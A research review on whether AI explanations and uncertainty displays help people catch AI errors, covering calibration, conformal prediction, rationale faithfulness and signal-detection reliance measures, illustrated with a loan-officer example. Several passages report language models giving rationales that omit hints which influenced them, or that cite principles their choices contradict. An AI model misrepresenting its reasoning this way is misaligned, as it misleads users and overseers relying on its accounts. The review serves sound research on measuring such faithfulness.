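In this experiment, the certainty figure was unrelated to whether a verdict was right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment, lists the eight claims. Two of the four right verdicts had high certainty and two had low certainty, and the four wrong verdicts were split the same way. This balance let the researchers separate the effect of certainty from the effect of correctness. But it also meant that following the percentage could not help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, and that the uncertainty explanations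 gave reasons for an uninformative number. Explaining a more informative number might have helped.

The documents may also have hidden a benefit. In a pilot that asked people to judge whether the claims were true, they tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. The researchers changed the question, so that people would rely less on the documents, but participants in the main experiment still named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. Of those without an explanation, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent of those with one. The explanations seem to have saved people some reading without making their choices noticeably better or worse.

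Sun reports that people used the AI's verdict 50 per cent of the time when they said they had relied on the documents, and 64 per cent when they had not. But people chose when to rely on the documents, and may have done so mainly when they already had doubts.

Warren and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, which by convention is around 0.5. That is several times the average gain of 0.09 that Haag found for explanations. Their study could easily have missed a small benefit.

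### Probabilities, ranges, words and highlighted passages

A designer can show the loan officer uncertainty as a single number, such as "65 per cent", or as a range, such as 55 to 75 per cent, which also indicates how firm the estimate is. In their second experiment, Marusich and colleagues compared these two forms with 600 people. They also drew the estimate either as a needle on a scale or as a plot of dots, which shows in more detail how the probabilities are spread. They had predicted that ranges would work better than single numbers, and that dots would work better than a needle for showing ranges. The choice of display made no significant difference to people's accuracy or to the link between their confidence and accuracy.

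This suggests that the choice between a number and a range matters little for a bank, at least for yes-or-no decisions. An officer who has to approve or decline does not obviously need to know how wide the range is, though she may need to when deciding whether to gather more information, an option participants did not have.

Words such as "probably" are easier to fit into a sentence, but readers may disagree about how likely "probably" is. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which a language model began some answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...". Over-reliance fell, but such phrases might also make readers reject more correct answers.

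Highlighting marks the words or passages that most influenced the AI. According to Warren and colleagues, earlier fact-checking experiments suggest that highlights do little to help people judge whether a claim is true and can lead them to follow wrong advice. Most highlights show what the AI relied on, which is not enough to tell a reader whether it was unsure. The explanations in the 2026 experiment came closer to showing why the AI was unsure because they quoted the passages that conflicted, but some participants found them contradictory and confusing.

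An AI can also list every answer it has not ruled out. A doctor might see three possible diagnoses instead of one with a percentage. The loan officer would learn less from a list containing both "approve" and "decline" than from a percentage, because the list would show only that the AI is unsure. Neither Marusich and colleagues nor Warren and colleagues tested such lists. A fair test would need a task with more than two possible answers, such as the dot experiment with its four colours.

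### From a language model's probabilities to the reader's belief

With a language model, three kinds of confidence can differ. The model's internal confidence is the probability it assigns to possible answers as it generates text. Its stated confidence is what appears in the answer, such as "I am fairly sure" or "90 per cent". The reader's inferred confidence is how likely she thinks the answer is to be right. A model's internal probabilities might be informative, but if it writes every answer in the same assured tone, the reader gets none of that information.

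Li and Steyvers found large differences in how well language models' internal probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, and they call estimating this confidence an open research problem. They also cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people could identify a model's right answers more accurately when the model had high metacognitive sensitivity and conveyed its confidence effectively in its explanations.

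Warren and colleagues avoided one of these gaps by calculating the certainty percentage from the model's internal probabilities instead of prompting the model to state one. They based it on entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread across the possible answers, so a low percentage meant that no answer clearly stood out. For the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, the AI correctly gave the verdict "false", with a certainty of 31 per cent. A reader who sees only two possible verdicts might still mistake that figure for the probability that the verdict was right, and conclude that the AI had rated the claim as probably true.

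A fluent written explanation can widen the gap again by making a doubtful answer sound certain. When the AI's certainty was low, people who read an explanation used the verdict 50.0 per cent of the time, compared with 43.8 per cent for people who did not. Explanations may have led people to give a low percentage less weight, but the difference between the groups did not depend significantly on certainty, so the pattern may be due to chance.

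The experiment also did not measure inferred confidence directly. Participants rated their confidence in their own decisions, and a participant who distrusts an answer can be very confident in her decision not to use it. To find where the gap arises, researchers would have to record the model's internal probability and stated confidence for each answer, and ask readers how likely they think it is to be right.

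### Explanations and uncertainty in one experiment

To find out whether explanations and uncertainty estimates work better together than separately, researchers need four groups: advice alone, advice with an explanation, advice with an uncertainty estimate, and advice with both. At least three studies from 2025 and 2026 combine the two. In the fact-checking experiment, everyone saw the AI's certainty, so no group received advice alone or advice with only an explanation. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2025) has no group that received an explanation without an estimate.

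The third study, *The Effect of Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification on Medical Students’ Perspectives* (Toh, Cai and colleagues, 2025), is more about opinions than errors. It involved 131 medical students in Singapore and China and used cancer screening as the example. Toh, Cai and colleagues report that explanations and uncertainty estimates both made the AI more usable, which doesn't necessarily mean that users caught more of its mistakes. They also report that students needed more clinically relevant explanations.

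Earlier experiments, as Papantonis and Belle describe them, give little reason to expect that adding explanations will improve accuracy much. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that showing the AI's confidence improved joint accuracy more than explanations did. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that people and AI together outperformed either alone when people saw the AI's confidence, and that adding explanations did not improve performance further.

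Papantonis and Belle asked 112 people (120 according to their abstract) to predict whether individuals earned more than $100,000 a year. One group saw only the AI's prediction. A second group also saw the prediction's probability. A third saw both of these and the AI's recall, which is the share of people in each income class that the AI correctly identifies. The fourth saw all three, plus SHAP charts for the single prediction and for the model as a whole. Everyone practised on 12 cases with the right answers and then judged 16 more, giving a first answer before seeing any advice.

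The AI was right on 75 per cent of the cases. With advice, the three groups shown uncertainty information scored significantly above 75 per cent, but the group shown only predictions did not. The researchers conclude that uncertainty estimates are enough to improve accuracy. But comparing each group with 75 per cent does not show that the groups differ from one another. The group shown only predictions improved significantly on its first answers, while the two groups shown the most information did not, partly because they had started out more accurate.

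The group with explanations also had to answer at least two of three questions about the charts correctly, and the researchers excluded those who failed. The other groups did not have to pass a test like this, so the explanation group may have contained more careful people from the start.

Extra information may even have weakened the response to uncertainty. People who saw the probability alone said they relied on the AI 19 per cent more when it was confident than when it was not. This difference nearly disappeared in the groups that also saw recall rates, with or without explanations. When both the person and the AI were confident, advice slightly lowered accuracy in the group with explanations. Papantonis and Belle suspect over-reliance, but this was the only significant drop among sixteen combinations of group and confidence, so it could be due to chance.

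The explanations did help people understand the AI. In a final test, those who had seen the charts were better at identifying the most important inputs, working out which changes would alter a prediction, and predicting the AI's output. People also had to judge whether each of two AI predictions was right. The researchers do not list error detection among the improvements in their summary, but two questions are too few to show anything except a very large effect.

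## Checking that the tool can reveal errors before testing people

In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, the AI's certainty was as high for wrong verdicts as for right ones, so nobody could have used it to tell which verdicts were wrong. A researcher who overlooked this might conclude that people ignore uncertainty estimates or need training to use them. Researchers can avoid that mistake by checking the tool before they recruit anyone. They need only a set of past cases with known answers, such as loans since repaid or defaulted on, together with the AI's advice and the display for each case.

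A display that contains no information about errors cannot help anyone find them, but it can still change accuracy. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps of the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 points over the AI's prediction alone, while heatmaps of randomly chosen words raised it by 7 points. The random heatmaps probably led people to follow the AI more often, which improves accuracy when the AI is better at the task than they are. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that written explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers.

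### Where an uncertainty estimate comes from

Most classifiers assign a probability to each possible answer, and the loan officer's "65 per cent" may be the probability of "decline". This number takes no extra computation, but it comes from a single model and doesn't show why the model is unsure.

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same data or on parts of it. Seuss (2021) explains in *Bridging the Gap Between Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification to Enhance Trustability* that the models' agreement serves as the measure of confidence. If five models each put an applicant's chance of default at 65 per cent, their agreement suggests that the doubt is aleatoric, meaning it comes from noise in the data. If they instead give 95, 90, 90, 30 and 20 per cent, the average is still 65, but the disagreement suggests that the doubt is epistemic and that the officer's own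 experience may help.

Conformal prediction produces a list of answers instead of a percentage. Suppose the bank checks 1,000 past loans and finds that, for 900 of them, the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 30 per cent. For each new applicant, the tool then lists every answer that reaches 30 per cent. An applicant with 65 per cent for "decline" and 35 per cent for "approve" gets both answers, and one with 85 and 15 gets only "decline". About 90 per cent of the lists will contain the right answer, provided the new applicants resemble the old ones. But a list with both answers always contains the right one, so if half the lists are like that, the single-answer lists could be right only 80 per cent of the time and the overall figure would still be 90 per cent.

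With language models, developers can also ask the model to state its confidence, or sample several answers to the same question and measure how often they agree. A third method is to train a probe, a small classifier that estimates confidence from the model's internal activity.

### Calibration and ranking

Researchers check calibration by grouping past cases by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right. If the AI states 80 per cent, it should be right about 80 per cent of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here is an invented example with 1,000 loans:

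| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 504 | 96 | 84% |
| 65% | 400 | 296 | 104 | 74% |

The gaps are 6 and 9 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2 points.

The other check is how reliably the estimate gives wrong outputs lower confidence than right ones. The bank could review every case below a chosen confidence level. Raising that level would catch more wrong outputs but also send more right ones for review. The ROC curve plots the share of wrong outputs caught against the share of right outputs sent needlessly, and the area under it (AUC) summarises the trade-off across all levels. Li and Steyvers varied this AUC in their dot experiment. In the loan example, the AUC is about 0.58 with ties counted as half, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

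The bank can fix the calibration by showing 84 per cent instead of 90, and 74 instead of 65. The ECE for these loans then falls to zero, but the AUC stays at 0.58 because each loan is still in the same group. So relabelling can't make an estimate better at finding errors. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, argue that AI systems should report how well their confidence separates right from wrong answers, so that users know how much attention to give that confidence.

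The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Apart from small errors due to grouping, it splits into three parts:

*Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + variance of the outcomes*

Resolution measures how much the share of right answers in each group differs from the overall share, so higher is better. The last part depends only on how often the AI is right.

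Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three signals on 842 questions put to small Qwen2.5 models:

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

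A buyer who looked only at expected calibration error (ECE) would choose stated confidence, which was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE was low because it stayed near the overall share of right answers, 28 per cent. Stated confidence also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. Ratings from 0 to 100 correlated at only 0.13 with ratings in five verbal categories.

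Larger models have similar problems. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its confidence after it had answered. The AUC was 0.70 on both trivia questions and logic puzzles, but the ECE was 0.08 on trivia and 0.47 on puzzles. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released up to early 2026 on 200 questions with four options each. Five had worse Brier scores than someone who guesses at random and always states 25 per cent. Good results on one task or from one model may not carry over to another, so researchers need to test the tool that participants will see.

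### Unfamiliar cases and repeated mistakes

An estimate can pass both checks on past applications but fail them on new ones. Suppose the bank has lent only to salaried employees and now accepts the self-employed. The model's probabilities still add up to 100 per cent, but it may put 95 per cent on a wrong answer. The models in an ensemble may all make the same mistake, because they were trained on the same past clients. The conformal guarantee no longer applies, because the new applicants differ from those the bank used to set the threshold.

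Kale's experiments suggest that missing knowledge harms confidence estimates more than an unfamiliar form of question does. When Kale translated English questions into Marathi, an Indian language, calibration followed largely the same pattern. The confidence estimates were substantially worse on 201 new questions about local events in the Marathi-speaking region.

Agreement among sampled answers fails to reveal errors when a language model repeats the same mistake. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which a measure of disagreement detected errors with an AUC of 0.88 when the sampled answers varied, but only 0.46 when they were all wrong in the same way. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made the models more accurate but their remaining errors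 more alike. On one set of maths problems, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 38 to 51 per cent in the smaller model.

Researchers should therefore run both checks on a separate set of unfamiliar cases, using the same model and settings as the experiment. In the smaller Qwen3 model, an answer with a higher probability was more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on.

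### Whether an explanation reflects what the model computed

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. For the loan officer's chart, researchers can test whether changing the input with the longest bar moves the prediction more than changing an input with a short bar. They can also replace the model's learned weights with random ones. If the chart hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned.

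A language model's rationale for its answer may sound plausible without describing how the model reached that answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a test that inserts an extra detail into the input. For example, researchers might add to a loan application that the applicant plays in a brass band. A faithful rationale mentions the band if, and only if, that detail changed the advice. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models often failed to mention hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

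Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested instead whether a rationale helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. The observer sees the model's answer about one patient, for example, and predicts its answer about another patient who differs in one or two respects. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the rationale delivers:

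*(accuracy with the rationale − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)*

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rationales produced 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement in observers' predictions, but 5 to 15 per cent of the rationales led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and its rationale cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

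The observers in this test were other language models, so a loan officer might learn less from the same rationales. Chance may also have affected the results, since each model answered each case only once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness must allow for answers that vary from run to run. Researchers can do this by repeating each case.

Average faithfulness can also hide failures on the model's wrong answers, which matter most here. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined circuits, small sets of a model's internal components that researchers offer as an explanation of how it does a task. Most of the circuits reproduced the model's right answers much better than its specific wrong ones. Since most outputs of a useful AI are right, they dominate the average, so researchers need to score the wrong ones separately.

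### Whether explanations of wrong outputs look different

A faithful explanation may still not reveal an error. If an AI advises a bank to approve a loan and the applicant loses his job a month later and can't repay, the chart explaining the advice may have been accurate and looked like the charts for loans that were repaid. Researchers therefore also need to test whether a simple classifier can distinguish explanations of wrong outputs from explanations of right ones.

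In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the reasons models give for their answers. Four language models labelled what teachers were doing in maths lessons, such as restating a pupil's answer, and gave reasons for each label. Using only those reasons, the best classifier correctly judged whether the label was right or wrong in 81 per cent of 6,110 cases. Based on the published figures, always guessing the more common outcome would have been right about 54 per cent of the time. Reasons for wrong labels contained more hedging words, such as "might", and were usually longer.

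Some of this success may have come from recognising the label instead of the error. A rationale usually reveals which label it defends, and some labels are wrong more often than others. When the researchers trained a separate classifier for each label, the F1 score was 0.86 for one label but only 0.48 and 0.46 for two that required more interpretation. Errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet were harder to detect than those by GPT-5. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that the difference between good and bad rationales may shrink as models write more fluently. They also say that a reader would not easily see which of two sample rationales was wrong.

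In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025), rationales for wrong answers included more evidence against the answer than rationales for right ones. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) followed how a model's uncertainty changed as it worked through school arithmetic problems. After 300 tokens, or word fragments, the pattern predicted with an AUC of up to 0.80 whether the final answer would be right. The length of the reasoning is a cruder signal. *U-Space* (2026) found that lengths for right and wrong answers overlapped too much to judge individual answers by length.

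An explanation may also repeat what the uncertainty estimate shows. In *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), the size of an explanation helped detect misclassified images, but only about as well as the model's confidence. If the officer already sees a percentage, researchers should test whether adding the explanation improves the classifier's judgements.

A tool that fails this test may still help users who know something the AI does not. Suppose the chart shows that the advice to decline rests mostly on the applicant being a new client, but the officer knows that he spent ten years as a client of a bank that hers has just taken over. She can spot the mistake from the chart, even though the chart might look the same for hundreds of sound recommendations. Researchers who expect this benefit should say in advance what users know that the AI does not, and check that the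 test cases call for that knowledge.

### The most that users could gain

Once researchers know how often a tool flags right and wrong outputs, they can calculate how much it could help. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 applications, and a flag marks 12 of the 20 wrong outputs and 8 of the 80 right ones. The officer accepts the advice on the 80 unflagged applications, of which 72 are right, and decides the 20 flagged ones herself. The total is then:

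*72 + 20 × her accuracy on the flagged applications*

| Her accuracy on the flagged applications | Right decisions on them | Total right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 92 |
| 70% | 14 | 86 |
| 45% | 9 | 81 |
| 40% | 8 | 80 |

Even an officer who judges every flagged application correctly can get only 92 of the 100 applications right, because the flag misses eight of the AI's errors. If she judges fewer than 40 per cent of the flagged applications correctly, she would do better to ignore the flag and accept the AI's advice, which is right on 8 of those 20.

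Her accuracy on all applications is a poor guide to this gain. An officer who is right on 75 per cent overall might be right on only 45 per cent of the flagged ones, because the applications that are hard for the AI are also hard for her. With the tool, she would reach 81 per cent. A colleague who is right on 65 per cent overall, but on 70 per cent of the flagged ones, would reach 86 per cent. The source of the uncertainty therefore matters, because no officer will do well on the flagged applications if most of them have outcomes that are close to random. A small pilot in which people decide the flagged cases without advice would show how well they do on them before the main experiment.

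False alarms also affect the result. If the flag marked 16 correct outputs instead of 8, as in the earlier invented example, the AI would be right on 57 per cent of the flagged applications. The officer with 45 per cent accuracy would lower the total to about 77.

Decision theorists compare people with an ideal user, like the one calculated for the dot experiment, who makes the best possible use of the same information. In the example with eight false alarms, 12 of the 20 flagged recommendations are wrong. Since the only options are to approve or decline, someone who reversed every flagged recommendation would get 84 applications right. The officer with 45 per cent accuracy gets three fewer right by using her own judgement. The officer with 70 per cent accuracy already does as well as an ideal user who knows the advice, the flag and her opinion.

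*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures the ideal user's gain over the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following the person. In the example, always following the AI gives 80, so combining the two could add at most 6 points for the stronger judge of flagged cases and 4 for the weaker. If a study found a gain of 3 points, that would be three quarters of the possible gain if the maximum were 4, but only one quarter if it were 12.

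Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal user who already has the AI's inputs and its prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Explanations can therefore help only because people overlook information or use it poorly. To estimate how much an explanation could help, researchers first collect the decisions people make without it. They then calculate how much better an ideal user could do with those decisions and the explanation than with the decisions alone. When Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment on judging the tone of product reviews, they found that the explanations could add almost nothing. The explanations had changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points, so the researchers could have used the calculation before the experiment to see that a large improvement was unlikely.

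The benchmark can be too high or too low. With images or long texts, a statistical model may memorise the cases, making it look as if an ideal user would never be wrong. Researchers therefore need to group similar cases and test the estimate on new ones. If people know things that are missing from the records, a benchmark based only on the records will be too low. Including people's unaided decisions partly corrects for this, because those decisions reflect what they know.

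The same calculation can guide the design of the tool. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a version of SHAP that highlights information people had not used in their own decisions. In an online experiment, people who saw it alongside an ordinary SHAP chart reduced their errors more than people who saw only the ordinary chart or no explanation.

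## Measuring error detection and reliance

Once a tool has passed the checks on past cases, researchers can give it to people. For each case they record whether the AI's advice was right and whether the user accepted it, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Error caught |
| Advice is right | Good advice used | Under-reliance |

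The rate of over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that users accept, and the rate of under-reliance is the share of right outputs that they reject. When there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer, so final accuracy is:

*(wrong outputs rejected + right outputs accepted) ÷ all outputs*

Suppose a loan officer choosing between two possible answers sees 80 right and 20 wrong AI outputs, without explanations or uncertainty estimates. She rejects 8 of the right outputs and 6 of the wrong ones. Her under-reliance is 10 per cent, because she rejected 8 of 80 right outputs, and her over-reliance is 70 per cent, because she accepted 14 of 20 wrong ones. Her final accuracy is 78 per cent, lower than the 80 per cent she would have reached by accepting everything. Rejecting advice improves accuracy in a two-answer task only if more than half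 of the rejected outputs are wrong, and only 6 of her 14 were.

Researchers often report only half of this table. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen reported over-reliance, but five of those did not report under-reliance. If a study measures only over-reliance, a tool that makes people reject all AI advice will get a perfect score.

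### Measures that need a first answer

An officer who accepts "decline" may have followed the AI, or she may have reached the same answer herself. Researchers can separate the two by asking for an answer before they show the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. (Asking has costs of its own, which matter when choosing the comparison conditions.)

Suppose the officer's first answer conflicts with 20 of the 80 right outputs and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she is right on 70 applications by herself. After seeing the advice, she switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the first 20 conflicts and 4 of the other 10. She never abandons an answer that the AI shares. Her final decisions are then the same as before, but researchers can calculate more from them:

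| Measure | Definition | The officer | Experiments using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Share of final answers that are right | 78% | 16 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | When she was wrong and the AI right, how often she switched | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | When she was right and the AI wrong, how often she kept her answer | 6 of 10 (60%) | 9 |
| Agreement | Share of final answers that match the AI's | 86% | 8 |
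| Switching | When the two differed, how often she moved to the AI's answer | 16 of 30 (53%) | 8 |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | When the two differed, how often she ended up right | 18 of 30 (60%) | 5 |

Raees and Papangelis left out experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the counts understate how common these three measures are in the field.

Agreement and switching cannot show whether reliance was appropriate, because neither measure takes into account whether the advice was right. The officer agreed with the AI on 86 applications. Her final accuracy would have been 94 per cent if the 14 outputs she rejected were all wrong, but 66 per cent if they were all right. Her 16 switches are almost as uninformative, since her final accuracy after them could have been anything from 66 to 86 per cent.

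RAIR and RSR account for who was right, but they cover only cases where the first answer differs from the advice. On 10 of the 20 wrong outputs, the officer had made the same mistake as the AI. A good uncertainty display might lead her to reconsider these cases, but RSR would not count any errors she corrected.

Researchers also need to state what they divide by. In their main text, Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance as accepting wrong advice. The officer accepted 14 of 20 wrong outputs, or 70 per cent. In their appendix, they count only the cases where advice changed a right first answer to a wrong one, and divide by all initial disagreements with the advice. By that measure, the same officer's over-reliance is 4 out of 30, or 13 per cent.

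### Sensitivity and readiness to reject

A tool can make users better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or it can make them more willing to reject any output. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) explains that the theory models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Here the signal is a wrong output, the evidence is the officer's doubt, and reporting the signal means rejecting the output. The officer feels some doubt about every output, usually more about the wrong ones.

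Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between her average doubt about wrong outputs and her average doubt about right ones, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A lower criterion means that she is readier to reject. Both come from the same two shares:

*d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)*

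*c = −½ × [z(share of wrong advice rejected) + z(share of right advice rejected)]*

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 30 per cent becomes −0.52 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28. Without a tool, the officer rejects 30 per cent of wrong advice and 10 per cent of right advice, so her d′ is −0.52 + 1.28 = 0.76. Someone who rejects wrong and right advice equally often has a d′ of 0.

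Now suppose the bank tries two tools on the same 100 applications:

| | No tool | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 80) | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 22.5% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.28 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 72% | 82% |

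Both tools raise the number of errors the officer catches from 6 to 10. Tool A does so only by making her more suspicious of all the AI's advice, and her accuracy falls. Tool B makes her better at telling wrong advice from right, and it is the only tool that raises her accuracy above the AI's 80 per cent.

Final accuracy alone would have ranked these tools correctly, but accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. If half of the outputs were wrong and the officer rejected the same shares as before, tool A would raise her accuracy from 60 to 64 per cent. A researcher who tested the tool on those outputs might recommend it to a bank where it would do harm. Her d′ would be 0.76 in both settings, with or without the tool.

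The same model shows how much the officer could gain by changing her threshold. With a d′ of 0.76 and an AI that is wrong on one output in five, she would do best with a threshold that rejects only two or three outputs in a hundred, which would make her right about 80.4 per cent of the time. The AI alone is right 80 per cent of the time, so she can hardly beat it unless her sensitivity improves. With tool B, the best threshold would give about 83 per cent. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* divides the loss in a similar way without assuming bell curves. One part is due to following the AI too often or too seldom, and the other is due to failing to tell cases apart.

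When each person sees few wrong outputs, someone may reject all of them, which makes z infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Someone who rejects four out of four wrong outputs is then scored as 4.5 out of 5, or 90 per cent. The correction moves rates further towards 50 per cent in smaller samples, so everyone being compared should see the same number of wrong outputs.

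Researchers can avoid the correction by fitting one probit regression, which is built on the same bell curve, to all participants' decisions. The regression predicts rejection from whether the advice was wrong, whether the person had the tool, and the combination of the two. The coefficient for the combination estimates how much the tool changed d′, and the model can allow for differences between people and between cases.

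The formulas also assume that doubt about wrong outputs varies as much as doubt about right ones. Researchers cannot test this with a single pair of shares. If the assumption is false, a change in threshold alone can look like a change in sensitivity. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses an alternative called A′, which does not rely on bell curves. Researchers can check whether it leads to the same conclusion. Confidence ratings allow a better check because they show what the officer would have done with a stricter or looser threshold.

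### Higher accuracy without better detection

In a recent experiment, accuracy rose for the wrong reason. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75 per cent of the time. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with a written explanation.

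| | Advice only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Sensitivity (calculated) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Criterion (calculated) | 0.31 | 0.56 |

People who saw more information caught fewer errors, yet they made more correct decisions because they accepted more advice and most of it was right. The difference in sensitivity is small enough to be due to chance. Both groups would have done better by accepting all the advice. Mishra and colleagues also found that people treated agreement between the AI's two verdicts as a reason to follow it, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right no more often when its verdicts agreed.

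Mishra and colleagues define "appropriate reliance" as the correctness of the final decision. Explanations significantly improved appropriate reliance by that definition, but the researchers warn against concluding from this result alone that explanations help people catch errors.

Other experiments have found that the two kinds of reliance moved in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to a higher RAIR than feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than no explanation. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Either result could occur if people became more or less ready to reject the AI's advice, with no change in their sensitivity.

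Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, found a larger shift when people received advice from three AIs. In an income-prediction task, RAIR rose from 0.46 when the AIs were split to 0.90 when they were unanimous, while RSR fell from 0.60 to 0.21. Accuracy with initial disagreement rose only from 0.51 to 0.57. The unanimous cases were not randomly selected, so they may have differed from the split cases in other ways.

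*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest application of signal detection to AI advice. It reanalysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people's own judgement conflicted with the AI's, they mostly kept their first answer whether the AI was right or wrong, rejecting 80 per cent of wrong advice and 66 per cent of right advice. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43.

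Whether such stubbornness does harm depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. In one of the datasets, about deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 per cent of the time and people working alone 51 per cent, so people could have become much more accurate by accepting more advice, even if they never learned to spot an error. Accepting more advice can lower people's accuracy when they are more accurate than the AI.

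Four of the datasets also included explanations, in 16 conditions with more than 50,000 decisions. Berger, Analytis and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in how the explanations affected either sensitivity or readiness to reject. This is closer to a test of error detection than the accuracy results in most earlier reviews, and it gives little reason to think that explanations in general improve detection, though some may.

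### When rejecting wrong advice is not detecting an error

An officer who knows something about lending will reject a larger share of wrong outputs than of right ones even if she never looks at the advice. In the example, the officer's first answers conflicted with 10 of the 20 wrong outputs and 20 of the 80 right ones. If she had kept all her first answers, her d′ would have been 0.67, close to the 0.76 she reached after considering the advice.

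The ten datasets contain a similar result. Berger, Analytis and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement between the first person and the AI. The second person would side against the AI in 47 per cent of disagreements where it was wrong and 29 per cent of those where it was right. This gives a d′ of about 0.48, roughly the same as for people who saw the advice and chose whether to follow it. A positive d′ therefore does not show that people are monitoring the AI. Only a difference between equally skilled groups, one with the tool and one without, can show that the tool helped.

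The officer can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose the AI advises "decline" because the record lists a debt that the applicant has already repaid, but the officer approves the loan because the applicant seems pleasant. Her decision goes in the table as a caught error, although she would miss the same fault in the next file.

When there are more than two possible answers, someone can reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one. For example, a doctor may reject the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia and choose bronchitis when the patient has heart failure. Some experiments do not ask for a replacement answer. In the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, participants could either use the AI's verdict or do more research.

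Asking users to locate and correct the error separates these cases. After recording her decision, the officer marks the item in the file or the sentence in the explanation that she thinks is wrong, and gives the answer she thinks is right. Researchers can then report the share of wrong outputs she rejected, the share she also corrected, and the share for which she also located the error. None of the objective measures that Raees and Papangelis define requires users to say what is wrong.

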